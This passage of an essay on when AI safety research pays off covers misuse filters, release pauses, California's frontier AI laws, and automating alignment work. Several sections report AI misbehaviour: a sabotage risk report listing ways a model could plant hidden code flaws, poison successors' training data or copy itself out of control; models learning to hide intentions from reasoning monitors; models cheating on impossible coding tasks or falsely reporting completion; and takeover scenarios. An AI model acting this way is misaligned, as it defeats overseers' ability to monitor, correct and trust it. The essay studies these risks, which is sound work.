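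Developers can measure how well a filter performs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff describe asking the model, after each reply, to assess briefly whether the conversation was potentially harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The comparison can't reveal misuse that both methods missed, but the company can use it to measure improvement.

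Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate produces many false alarms when few conversations are harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the method would flag about 780 harmful conversations and almost 10,000 harmless ones in every million. That is tolerable for choosing which conversations people should review, but blocking a reply at every flag would annoy many customers. A developer with an imperfect filter therefore has to choose between letting more misuse through and blocking more legitimate work.

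In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while it was still working on the accuracy of the model's cybersecurity filters. It set the filters with a wider safety margin and warned that they would block some benign requests. Three weeks later it also used a temporarily wider margin for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had found no evidence in either model of a critical-severity jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards.

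Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, and that this had delayed some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

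The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a delay in training the next model, which Rojas (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That delay is separate from the pause on general release, which Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no date for ending the pause and no score that the filters must reach.

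### Why filters could delay a launch

| | Marking | Interpretability | Misuse filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A mark is easy to test for, but the White House pledge set no level of coverage | No reading at which a release stops | Measurable, with the required level set by the developer |
| Who has to act | Developers, campaigns, broadcasters and websites | The developer | The developer |
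| Who bears the cost of going without | Mostly readers and voters | Nobody visibly, until a model causes harm | Victims of misuse, and the developer whose product helped |
| Meanwhile | Unreliable detectors and voluntary labels | Tests of behaviour and checks on written reasoning | Wider filters, restricted access, then a pause |

Anthropic runs its own interpretability team and decides on its own releases, but there was no standard for what interpretability results a model needed before release. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 against making companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what the law should require. A release committee has the same problem. If it can't say what result would be good enough, it will wait indefinitely for the technique, and colleagues who want to launch can always reply that existing tests found nothing alarming.

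Watermarking AI-generated text failed even though Google could detect its own watermark in long texts with high confidence. No single company could make watermarking work everywhere, and a company that watermarked its text alone risked losing customers to one that didn't. Unmarked content mostly harmed people outside the company, such as misled voters and falsely accused students.

The company that builds the filters also measures them and decides on the release. It can also see the harm from going without them. Zhang and colleagues recall that suspected state-backed attackers used Claude in 2025 to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations, and criminal groups have since run similar campaigns. Waiting may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company could still sell Fable 5.2, which it had released three weeks before the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic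 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, although investors were also reacting to the training delay and Amodei's policy proposals.

A safety technique can go unused even when it has an owner. Anthropic had filters against biological weapons but left them switched off for its contractors for months. Anthropic also decides when the filters are good enough, and it can change its mind. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs such decisions, as voluntary, and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. A rival is also free to release a similar model with weaker filters.

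A law can make developers responsible for a safety technique, and impose consequences for not having it, when the market does not. The EU did this for one kind of harm in the same Omnibus that delayed the marking duty. According to the European Parliament, companies may not put AI systems on the European market that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards against it. A developer can't sell such a system there until it has those safeguards, whatever its competitors do. Regulators will still have to decide what counts as adequate.

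## What work is worth after it has missed its decision

Text watermarking came too late for the launch of ChatGPT, but 18 months later Google was using it on Gemini's text. Late work can keep part of its value (its residual value) in four ways. People may face the same decision again, as when a company releases a successor to a model. They may be able to reverse the decision, for example by withdrawing a model that runs on the company's own computers. The work may change how people think about later problems, even if nobody refers to it. Others may also reuse its method after its findings are out of date.

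When a decision will be repeated, we can roughly estimate what a late result is still worth. Suppose the outside team in the invented example, which missed the June vote by five days, had a result that would have led the committee to avoid 100 units of harm. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that the company will soon hold an equally important vote on a successor model, a 50 per cent chance that the result will still hold for that model, and a 50 per cent chance that the committee will act on it. The result is then worth about 20 units at the next vote (100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20 per cent of its original value. Because the chances multiply, the result would be worth nothing at that vote if any of them were zero.

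American welfare policy provides a real example. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a form of negative income tax, which guarantees families a minimum payment that shrinks as they earn more. Researchers ran four randomised experiments to test how such payments affected work and marriage. The House of Representatives passed Nixon's plan in 1970 and 1971, before any of the experiments had ended, but the plan never reached the Senate floor (Greenberg and Mandell, 1990, *Research Utilization in Policymaking*). President Carter proposed a similar scheme in 1977, which also failed. The experiments had shown that people would work somewhat less, and one suggested that more couples would separate. These findings put supporters on the defensive, although Greenberg and Mandell caution that they did not necessarily decide the outcome.

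### What officials do with research

In the 1970s the American sociologist Carol Weiss and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science research when making decisions. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports their answers.

| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No, never | 11% |
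| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but described no way of using it | 10% |
| Yes, and described general uses | 50% |
| Yes, and described specific uses | 7% |

In the clearest specific case, a federal official said data on alcoholics had led the agency to emphasize out-patient treatment more. But most officials said research gave them background or kept them up to date, and they could not separate it from what they had learned from colleagues, newspapers and their own work. Weiss called this gradual absorption "knowledge creep".

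Many officials also denied that they made decisions. When the team piloted the interview, asking officials what kinds of decisions they made caused so much discomfort that the team dropped the question. Proposals passed through many offices, and officials at each level of government thought that the real choices were made at another. Weiss added in a 1987 address, *Evaluation for Decisions*, that one study rarely changes the programme it examined. The main users tend to be senior officials or people elsewhere who are considering a similar programme. They hear of the findings from their staff, expert commissions, the press or interest groups.

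This evidence has limits. Weiss relied on officials' accounts of themselves, which were so positive that she doubted them until the details persuaded her. If officials can't say which study influenced them, they can't show that any study did. Another part of the project measured potential rather than actual use. According to class notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the team showed people summaries of 50 studies and asked whether they would be likely to rely on the findings if the issue came up. Greenberg and Mandell criticise surveys in this field for asking about research in general, as if it were all alike, and Weiss's opening questions did that too. She later found that gradual absorption was much less common in legislatures than in government agencies.

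Even so, her results weaken the claim that late work is wasted. If only 7 per cent of officials could describe a specific use of research, most studies that arrive on time don't change a particular decision either. A researcher who misses a deadline may therefore lose less than it seems, because the work was unlikely to change the decision anyway.

This argument applies less well to the release of a frontier model, where a few named people decide by a certain date and may have promised to act on certain results. None of this was true of Weiss's officials. Tests led OpenAI to strengthen Astra's safeguards because they arrived in time, and they could not have done so a year later.

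Decision-makers can also be very slow to absorb research. Weiss later studied D.A.R.E., a programme in which police officers taught American children to refuse drugs. Between 60 and 80 per cent of school districts used it. Her team interviewed staff in 16 districts and found that many districts were cutting back or ending the programme about eight years after the first evidence that it did not work. This was partly because teenage drug use no longer seemed to be a crisis, so the research may not fully explain the change. If OpenAI kept releasing new versions at the pace it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, it would release more than 40 in eight years.

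Gradual influence on how people think can't excuse a late warning about a particular model, because it doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime. The excuse is also easy to abuse, since nobody can disprove a claim that a report had this kind of influence. And mistaken ideas can spread the same way sound ones do.

### California's second attempt

California decided twice, exactly a year apart, whether to enact a law on frontier AI safety. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

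SB 1047 reached the governor in time, and he rejected it. If we take his message at face value, he lacked evidence. He asked a group of experts for a report, and they published a draft after 170 days and the final version after 261, on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended more openness from developers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm. It also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and since the draft. In May, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

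The legislature then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The table draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

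| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | In place before training starts | Publish information on risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a plan and follow it, but set its content themselves |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers report how far they used outsiders; no audits |
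| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | A reporting system for harm after release | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Clear protection | Protection for employees who deal with safety risks |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in cost | Thresholds that officials can update | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
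| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | Not among its main principles | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not among its main principles | Not required |

The duties to disclose information mostly survived in a weaker form, but the powers to stop a release were dropped. Still, under SB 53, a large developer that promises in its published plan to test models before release now has a legal duty to do so, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking the law.

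Some ideas were restored and then removed again. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits starting in 2030, because the expert report favoured outside assessment. Legislators removed them by September to meet opponents' concerns. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The July version would also have made developers publish how long outside evaluators had with a model before release and what limits the company had placed on them. The September version requires developers to disclose only how far evaluators were involved, so they can keep the length of access secret. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that evaluation firms also get no protection from retaliation.

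The year's delay does not seem to have produced the law Newsom described. Evidence of danger grew, yet the bill he signed was much narrower than the one he had vetoed. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite his objection to singling out large models, and imposed most duties only on the richest companies. Better evidence probably helped to justify a law, but industry opposition seems to have had more effect on its contents. This fits Leicht's warning that SB 1047 left behind an organised opposition, though the bill also left its supporters with a text to cut down and a year's practice in defending it.

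The expert report reached legislators through an expert commission, one of the routes for research that Weiss described. She noted that politicians like such commissions because the members have already settled most of the arguments. This report appeared in time to inform the 2025 session. The work with residual value was SB 1047, whose ideas on incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster all returned in the second bill.

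### Anthropic's practice run

Anthropic's pilot risk report was meant as practice. The company's policy would require a full argument about the danger of misaligned models once its models passed a capability threshold. None had reached it yet, and no developer had published such an argument. Bowman and colleagues therefore wrote one for models already in use, mainly Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May 2025. They chose completeness over speed, and by the time they published on 28 October, Anthropic had released newer models, which the report covered only briefly.

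The report came out more than five months after the release of Opus 4, but it was not meant to inform that decision. It concluded that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low, though not negligible. One of the three main grounds was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required it to work on its own for more than tens of minutes. By February 2026, METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The two measures are different, but Anthropic clearly could not reuse that argument for Opus 4.6 without new evidence.

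The method was easier to reuse. Bowman and colleagues listed nine ways a model could help cause a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. They then considered the obstacles to each one. They also tested how to involve outsiders, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. METR read the unredacted text and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them, but managed only one interview.

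One of those assumptions concerned Opus 4's written reasoning, which people monitor for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the report and later described publicly how it was addressing the problem in several models. According to Bowman and colleagues, the exercise as a whole supported changes in training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

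That finding could not affect the release of Opus 4, but it was useful for models Anthropic had yet to train. METR's other criticisms also improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR still thought Opus 4 could pursue simple misaligned aims without writing them down, although it agreed that the overall risk was very low.

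One hundred days after the pilot, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and promised a full sabotage report. METR published its review of that report 29 days after receiving a draft, compared with 69 days for the pilot. Practice probably helped, and METR may also have been quicker because it already knew Anthropic's models and arguments.

Specific advice is harder to trace. In the pilot review, METR urged Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Ten months later, the company found the overlooked January intrusion by Opus 4.6 while gathering records for METR. The discovery is the kind of result METR had hoped for, but no public document appears to link it to the pilot. If Anthropic followed the advice, it was too slow to catch the incident before releasing the model.

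### Releases that nobody can reverse

Late work is worth least when a developer has already published a model's weights for anyone to download. If a test finds a month later that the model gives real help with biological weapons, the developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies. The test is then worth almost nothing for the decision to release that model.

A result that arrives too late for its intended decision can still be useful to other people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise in which students without specialised training got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to find companies that might make the DNA without screening the order. A finding like this remains useful to those companies, which can tighten their checks, and to any developer about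 to publish a similar model.

Releasing a model's weights can also make later research more valuable. The committee notes that independent experts can examine open models but not the inner workings of closed ones. An outside team studying published weights has no time limit on its access and can run tests that a company might never have allowed. But this research becomes easier only when it is too late for its most important use, stopping the release.

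SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics thought this was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Committee amendments in July turned the requirement into a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut down a model under its control, and the September analysis of SB 53 does not list even that duty. Whatever its faults, the original provision would have done more than any other to preserve the value of late findings, because a developer that can shut down a model can still act on them.

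Other decisions are reversible at first but become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose early technical choices persisted after new risks emerged. Suppose fixing a flaw in a widely used AI system would prevent 80 units of harm. The fix costs 10 units at launch, and the cost doubles every six months as more businesses rely on the system.

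| Months after launch | Cost of the fix | Net value of a finding that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 |
| 12 | 40 | 40 |
| 18 | 80 | 0 |

The finding loses 10 units of value in the first six months of delay and 40 in the last six. In practice it would lose value even faster, because the flaw would do harm throughout the delay. A team that has just missed a launch therefore has good reason to hurry, since most of the value remains.

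Weiss found that some choices become fixed before anyone recognises them as choices. In one of her examples, a federal agency gets a call from a local programme with more applicants than places, and a staff member improvises an answer. Over the next few weeks, three more cities ask the same question and get the same advice, which soon becomes policy. Nobody could have told a researcher the decision date, because nobody knew they were making a decision. Staff at an AI company could set a model's level of access to internal systems in the same way, by answering one request at a time.

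### When late work keeps its value

| | Residual value is high if | It is close to zero if |
|---|---|---|
| Next decision | The same people will soon decide about a similar model | No such decision is coming, or the next model is too different |
| Control | The developer can still change or withdraw the system cheaply | Copies are public, or too many people depend on the system |
| Finding | It reveals a general weakness or an ability that successors will share | It is reassurance about a model that a stronger one has replaced |
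| Method | Others can repeat it on new models | The best models have saturated the test |

Late work can keep some value through any one of these routes. The pilot report's reassurance about Opus 4 soon went out of date, but Anthropic could use the review process again. Some routes are easier to check than others, because anyone can see whether a company repeated a test on its next model, but a claim to have changed how people think is nearly impossible to verify. Researchers can make a more convincing case for their work's lasting value if they name the later use before they miss the deadline, as Anthropic did when it called its report a rehearsal for a duty it expected to face.

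## How timing should affect the choice of research

Researchers choosing a project usually know less about how it will be used than Anthropic did when it wrote its pilot risk report. They have to guess when a decision will come, how long their work will take, and how much value it would keep if it were late. A simple formula shows how these guesses combine.

### A formula and an invented example

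Let L be a project's lead time and D the time from its start to the decision date. Let V be the value of the work if it is ready in time, and r its residual value as a share of V. Then:

Expected value = V × [P(L ≤ D) + r × P(L > D)] − cost

P(L ≤ D) is the chance that the work is ready by the decision date and has its full value, V. P(L > D) is the chance that it is late and is worth only r × V. The cost includes money, computing power, and the other work the researchers could have done in that time.

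Suppose a team can build a quick test in 3 months or develop a deeper technique in 18. Either would inform a decision that a company will make in 12 or 24 months, and nobody knows which. The test is worth 4 units and will be ready in time either way. The technique is worth 10, but it will be ready in time only if the company decides at 24 months. These figures leave out costs.

| Chance that the decision comes at 12 months | Residual share (r) | Quick test | Deeper technique |
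|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| 70% | 0 | 4 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| 70% | 1/7 | 4 | 10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 4 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 4 | 10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 5.1 |

With no residual value (r = 0), the technique is the better choice as long as the chance of the early date is below 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, the test is better unless r is more than 1/7, or about 14 per cent. That is a low threshold for a technique that the company could use on its next model. The technique also costs more because it takes 15 months longer. At even odds and with r = 0, it is worth only 1 unit more than the test before costs, so the test is better if each extra month costs more than 1/15 of a unit.

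Lead times are uncertain too. If the technique has a 20 per cent chance of taking 30 months instead of 18, its value at even odds falls from 5 to 4, no better than the test. The delays to the European AI standards show why researchers should take overruns seriously.

The team may be able to do both. If it builds the test first, the technique will be ready after 21 months, still in time for the later date. At even odds, and if the two values add, this order is worth 4 + 5 = 9. Starting with the technique is worth only 7, because the test would then miss the early date. Building the test first would be the worse order only if the decision fell between 18 and 21 months.

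The value a team adds also depends on whether someone else would have done the same work in time. If the chance of that is q, the team adds only (1 − q) of the work's value. Suppose the company has a 50 per cent chance of building the quick test itself, but only a 10 per cent chance of developing the technique. The team's test then adds 2 units. Even with a 70 per cent chance of the early date, the technique adds 2.7, so it becomes the better choice. This is a reason for outside researchers to leave obvious tests to developers, except where the test needs to be run independently.

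### Ord's case for waiting, and for not waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord asked a similar question about a much longer period in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Ord argues for waiting because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have wasted less effort because she would have known more.

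But Ord also gave reasons to start some kinds of work early. Course setting means working out whether a group is heading in the right direction, and a correction helps more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement covers skills, influence and better organisation, which are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours later. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

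His last reason was serial depth, meaning that some research steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Suppose half of the invented technique's 18 months consists of such steps, and extra people can share the work in the other half. Doubling the team cuts the lead time to 13.5 months and tripling it to 12, but no number of people can cut it below 9. If the decision comes at 12 months, a team that waits 4 months to start will be late, whatever its budget.

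Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons. He thought it justified doing some of the research early, but the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how to weigh it against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

Toby Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He meant these figures as illustrations. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives a field academic respectability or helps to attract people and money.

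The advice to delay specific research assumed that decades were available. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Among leading researchers, the median was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the true period is much shorter, people can already see the danger more clearly, and growth has less time to produce results. Both changes make specific research more attractive, so the same reasoning no longer supports delaying it.

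In 2026 someone recommended the article again on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on these risks discuss them, and asked whether the following decade had borne it out. Some evidence supports it. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for the most serious dangers is a case of nearsightedness. But if the field had waited for better models, it would have had few experienced people when those models arrived. Some of the people who had experience by then got it by doing research that is now obsolete.

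### Planning when the date is very uncertain

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecast a much shorter timeline than he had before. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that was doubling the pace of science and technology, was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. He thinks it is a mistake to plan for any single year in such a range, because a plan made for 2038 would neglect both the chance that such AI arrives much sooner and the opportunities if it comes later.

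Ord's own example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He had thought it was too late to write another one, but he put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at only 1 in 5. If a late book is worth nothing, the formula gives an expected value of V × 0.8, or 80 per cent of what the book would be worth if it were certain to arrive in time.

How much to discount late work depends heavily on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If 2030 were the deadline, the same book would keep less than half its value. Ord wrote before the summer of 2026, when Amodei thinks progress became drastically faster. A reader who agrees with Amodei should apply a larger discount than Ord did.

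Ord still defends slow projects, including foundational research, doctorates and new research fields. Ten years earlier he had met a researcher who was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they account for the chance of being too late. The best option is often several times better than the next, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best choice. AI governance is a success picked in hindsight, so it is weak evidence about how many slow projects fail.

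His advice about direct research has changed more. He now recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against AI arriving early. He also notes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes it more valuable now. But he suspects that specialists already focus so much on the next few years that they are betting on an early date instead of hedging against it.

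### Working on the early scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, developed the point about neglect soon after Ord's first article. If AI arrives soon, only the few people already in the field can work on its safety, whereas many more will have had time to contribute if it arrives late. An extra year of work should therefore make more difference in the early scenario, which may compensate for that scenario being less likely.

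He called human-level AI within 20 years "soon" and AI arriving 20 to 70 years away "later", and made two models to compare them. Both assume that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and each extra unit adds an amount inversely proportional to the total. An extra year of research therefore adds ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

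Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ if later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work the problem will ever get if AI comes later ÷ if soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done for the later scenario ÷ for the soon one | 1 to 10 | 3 |

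One model assumes that extra work today doesn't affect how much work other people do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon scenario is worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario. The other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 per cent increase today remains a 1 per cent increase until the solution is needed. The arrival date then doesn't affect the benefit, which depends only on the likelihood and the work already done. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario.

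Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that the scenarios were of broadly similar value and that the soon scenario might be getting too little attention. He thought that people dislike looking foolish, and that it is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on something that will probably seem a waste of time afterwards. But the estimates are wide enough to support very different conclusions. The model without growth gives 0.12 with the lowest figure in every row and 153 with the highest. Assuming a different rate of diminishing returns would also change the results.

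He used "soon" to mean by 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before then as after would put the first ratio at 1. With the other medians unchanged, the results would be 15 and 3, and both models would favour the early scenario. But the other medians are also out of date, because far more people now work on AI safety.

A more basic objection is that neither model includes lead time, so neither accounts for how little people may be able to achieve in the shortest scenarios. This hardly mattered when "soon" meant two decades, because most projects could be finished in time. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, less than 13 months from now. A technique that takes 18 months could not be ready by then, however neglected the problem is, because neglect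 raises V without raising P(L ≤ D).

Forethought, a research group, compared the value of work against AI takeover, meaning the loss of human control to AI, in scenarios where AI capable of it arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It expects money to be hard to spend in the 2027 scenario because there is too little time to set up projects and train people. Preventing a takeover also matters more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of the group's members estimated that it would go 29 and 54 per cent better if such AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because they thought a sudden arrival in 2027 would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. If the two dates were equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good by aiming at 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points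 there.

They thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition, and that funders probably don't. The figures are very uncertain. The two estimators disagreed by a factor of about four or five on the value of the future in 2027, and they wrote that making the estimates on another day could have reversed the ranking. The distinction between people and money is more reliable because it is based on lead times. An evaluator who already has the tools can finish a piece of work in three months, while a grant to start a new team may produce nothing usable for two years.

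### Which work to leave to AI systems

Ord noted in 2014 that later researchers might have better tools. Those tools now include AI systems that can do some of the research themselves. If these systems will soon do a year's work in a month, spending a year on that work now may be a waste, even if it would be finished in time to inform the decision.

*Automating AI safety* is a list of projects for making AI agents better at safety research. It suggests that a researcher with a large engineering project may do better to plan it in detail, complete ten small projects in six months while AI improves, and then finish the large one in two more months with AI's help. The large project would take seven months if started immediately, so waiting delays it by only one month and leaves time for the ten small ones. But this gain depends on the forecast that AI will improve. If AI is no better after six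 months, the large project will be ready after 13 months instead of 7.

The post recommends that organisations build software and gain experience before new AI systems arrive, rather than simply wait, because they need time to fit the systems into their work. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggests preparing tests and procedures into which developers can plug each new model on the day it is ready. He expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but still thinks it worthwhile because a head start of a few months would let people use each model to make the next one safer. Some things would stay slow even with very capable AI, such as securing buildings and hardware, changing how a company's staff behave, and persuading its leaders to give up scarce computing power. These need an early start for the same reason that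 serial work does.

How much human research still matters depends partly on how it combines with research done by AI. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, compares two possibilities. If the contributions are added together, and AI will eventually do 1,000 units of work, 10 units from people now make almost no difference. If they multiply, because people must direct the AI and judge its results, researchers who understand the subject 10 per cent better get 10 per cent more out of everything the AI does. Early research would then be worth doing for what it teaches the researchers, even if nobody uses the findings.

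A reader replied that supervisors' knowledge would not be the limit for long, and that better methods of overseeing AI would help more because they benefit every research topic. The reader recommended working now on three kinds of problem: those that people must solve before they can safely speed up research with AI, those that AI will do little to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and those that a few years of human effort could turn into problems AI can work on.

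*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* adds that a company can run thousands of AI agents at once, which helps much more with experiments that don't depend on one another than with theory that has a central unsolved question. Research that requires many steps in sequence is therefore the hardest to leave until later, and also the hardest to finish if people start it now.

Delegating safety research to AI may also come too late, even if it works. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner forecasts that AI will make most capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. He scored five areas of each out of 10 for how easily AI could speed them up, using seven weighted factors. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Nearly all of that gap comes from one factor, how easily researchers can tell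 whether they have made progress. Without it, the averages would be about 6.0 and 5.9. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and chose the weights himself, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that finding better ways to measure progress could help safety research a lot.

### What has to be finished before people can rely on AI's research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for having AI do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety still depends on a few slow humans, he argues, those humans will probably run out of time. He also argues that building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.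 If people could build a safe superintelligence alone, they could build the AI researcher first and have its help.

Carlsmith thinks using AI to do safety research has a real chance of working, but only if people can judge the research, can prevent the AI from scheming or get good work out of it anyway, and have enough time, data, staff and computing power. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. AI could do a great deal of this research, including work on how to check more philosophical research.

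Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that delegating alignment research to AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI is scheming. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that people often get wrong without noticing, such as how far a result from a small test model applies to a powerful one. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes they miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment they may come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

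Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose a scheming model has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. If all ten share one false assumption, it may pass them all half the time. Studies written by copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share blind spots too, but they expect the AI's errors to be harder to spot. Existing models give some cause for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished.

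They see two ways to train an AI for such judgements, and neither is ready. Developers could train it on tasks people can check and rely on its skill carrying over, but they would need a way to confirm that it had. Developers could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess, a form of scalable oversight, but existing methods don't reliably recombine the parts when the uncertainties are linked. Researchers can start testing both approaches now, for example on completed projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data.

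This work has its own decision date, the last day on which it could change whether a company relies on safety research done by AI. Hobbhahn points out that the order of the work also matters, because researchers should be able to measure whether a model knows it is being tested before they trust tests of its alignment. Without that measurement, the tests can be inconclusive, as Apollo's were for Claude Opus 4.6. Some safety work has already been delegated to AI without a formal decision, as when Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 debug the software used to test it.

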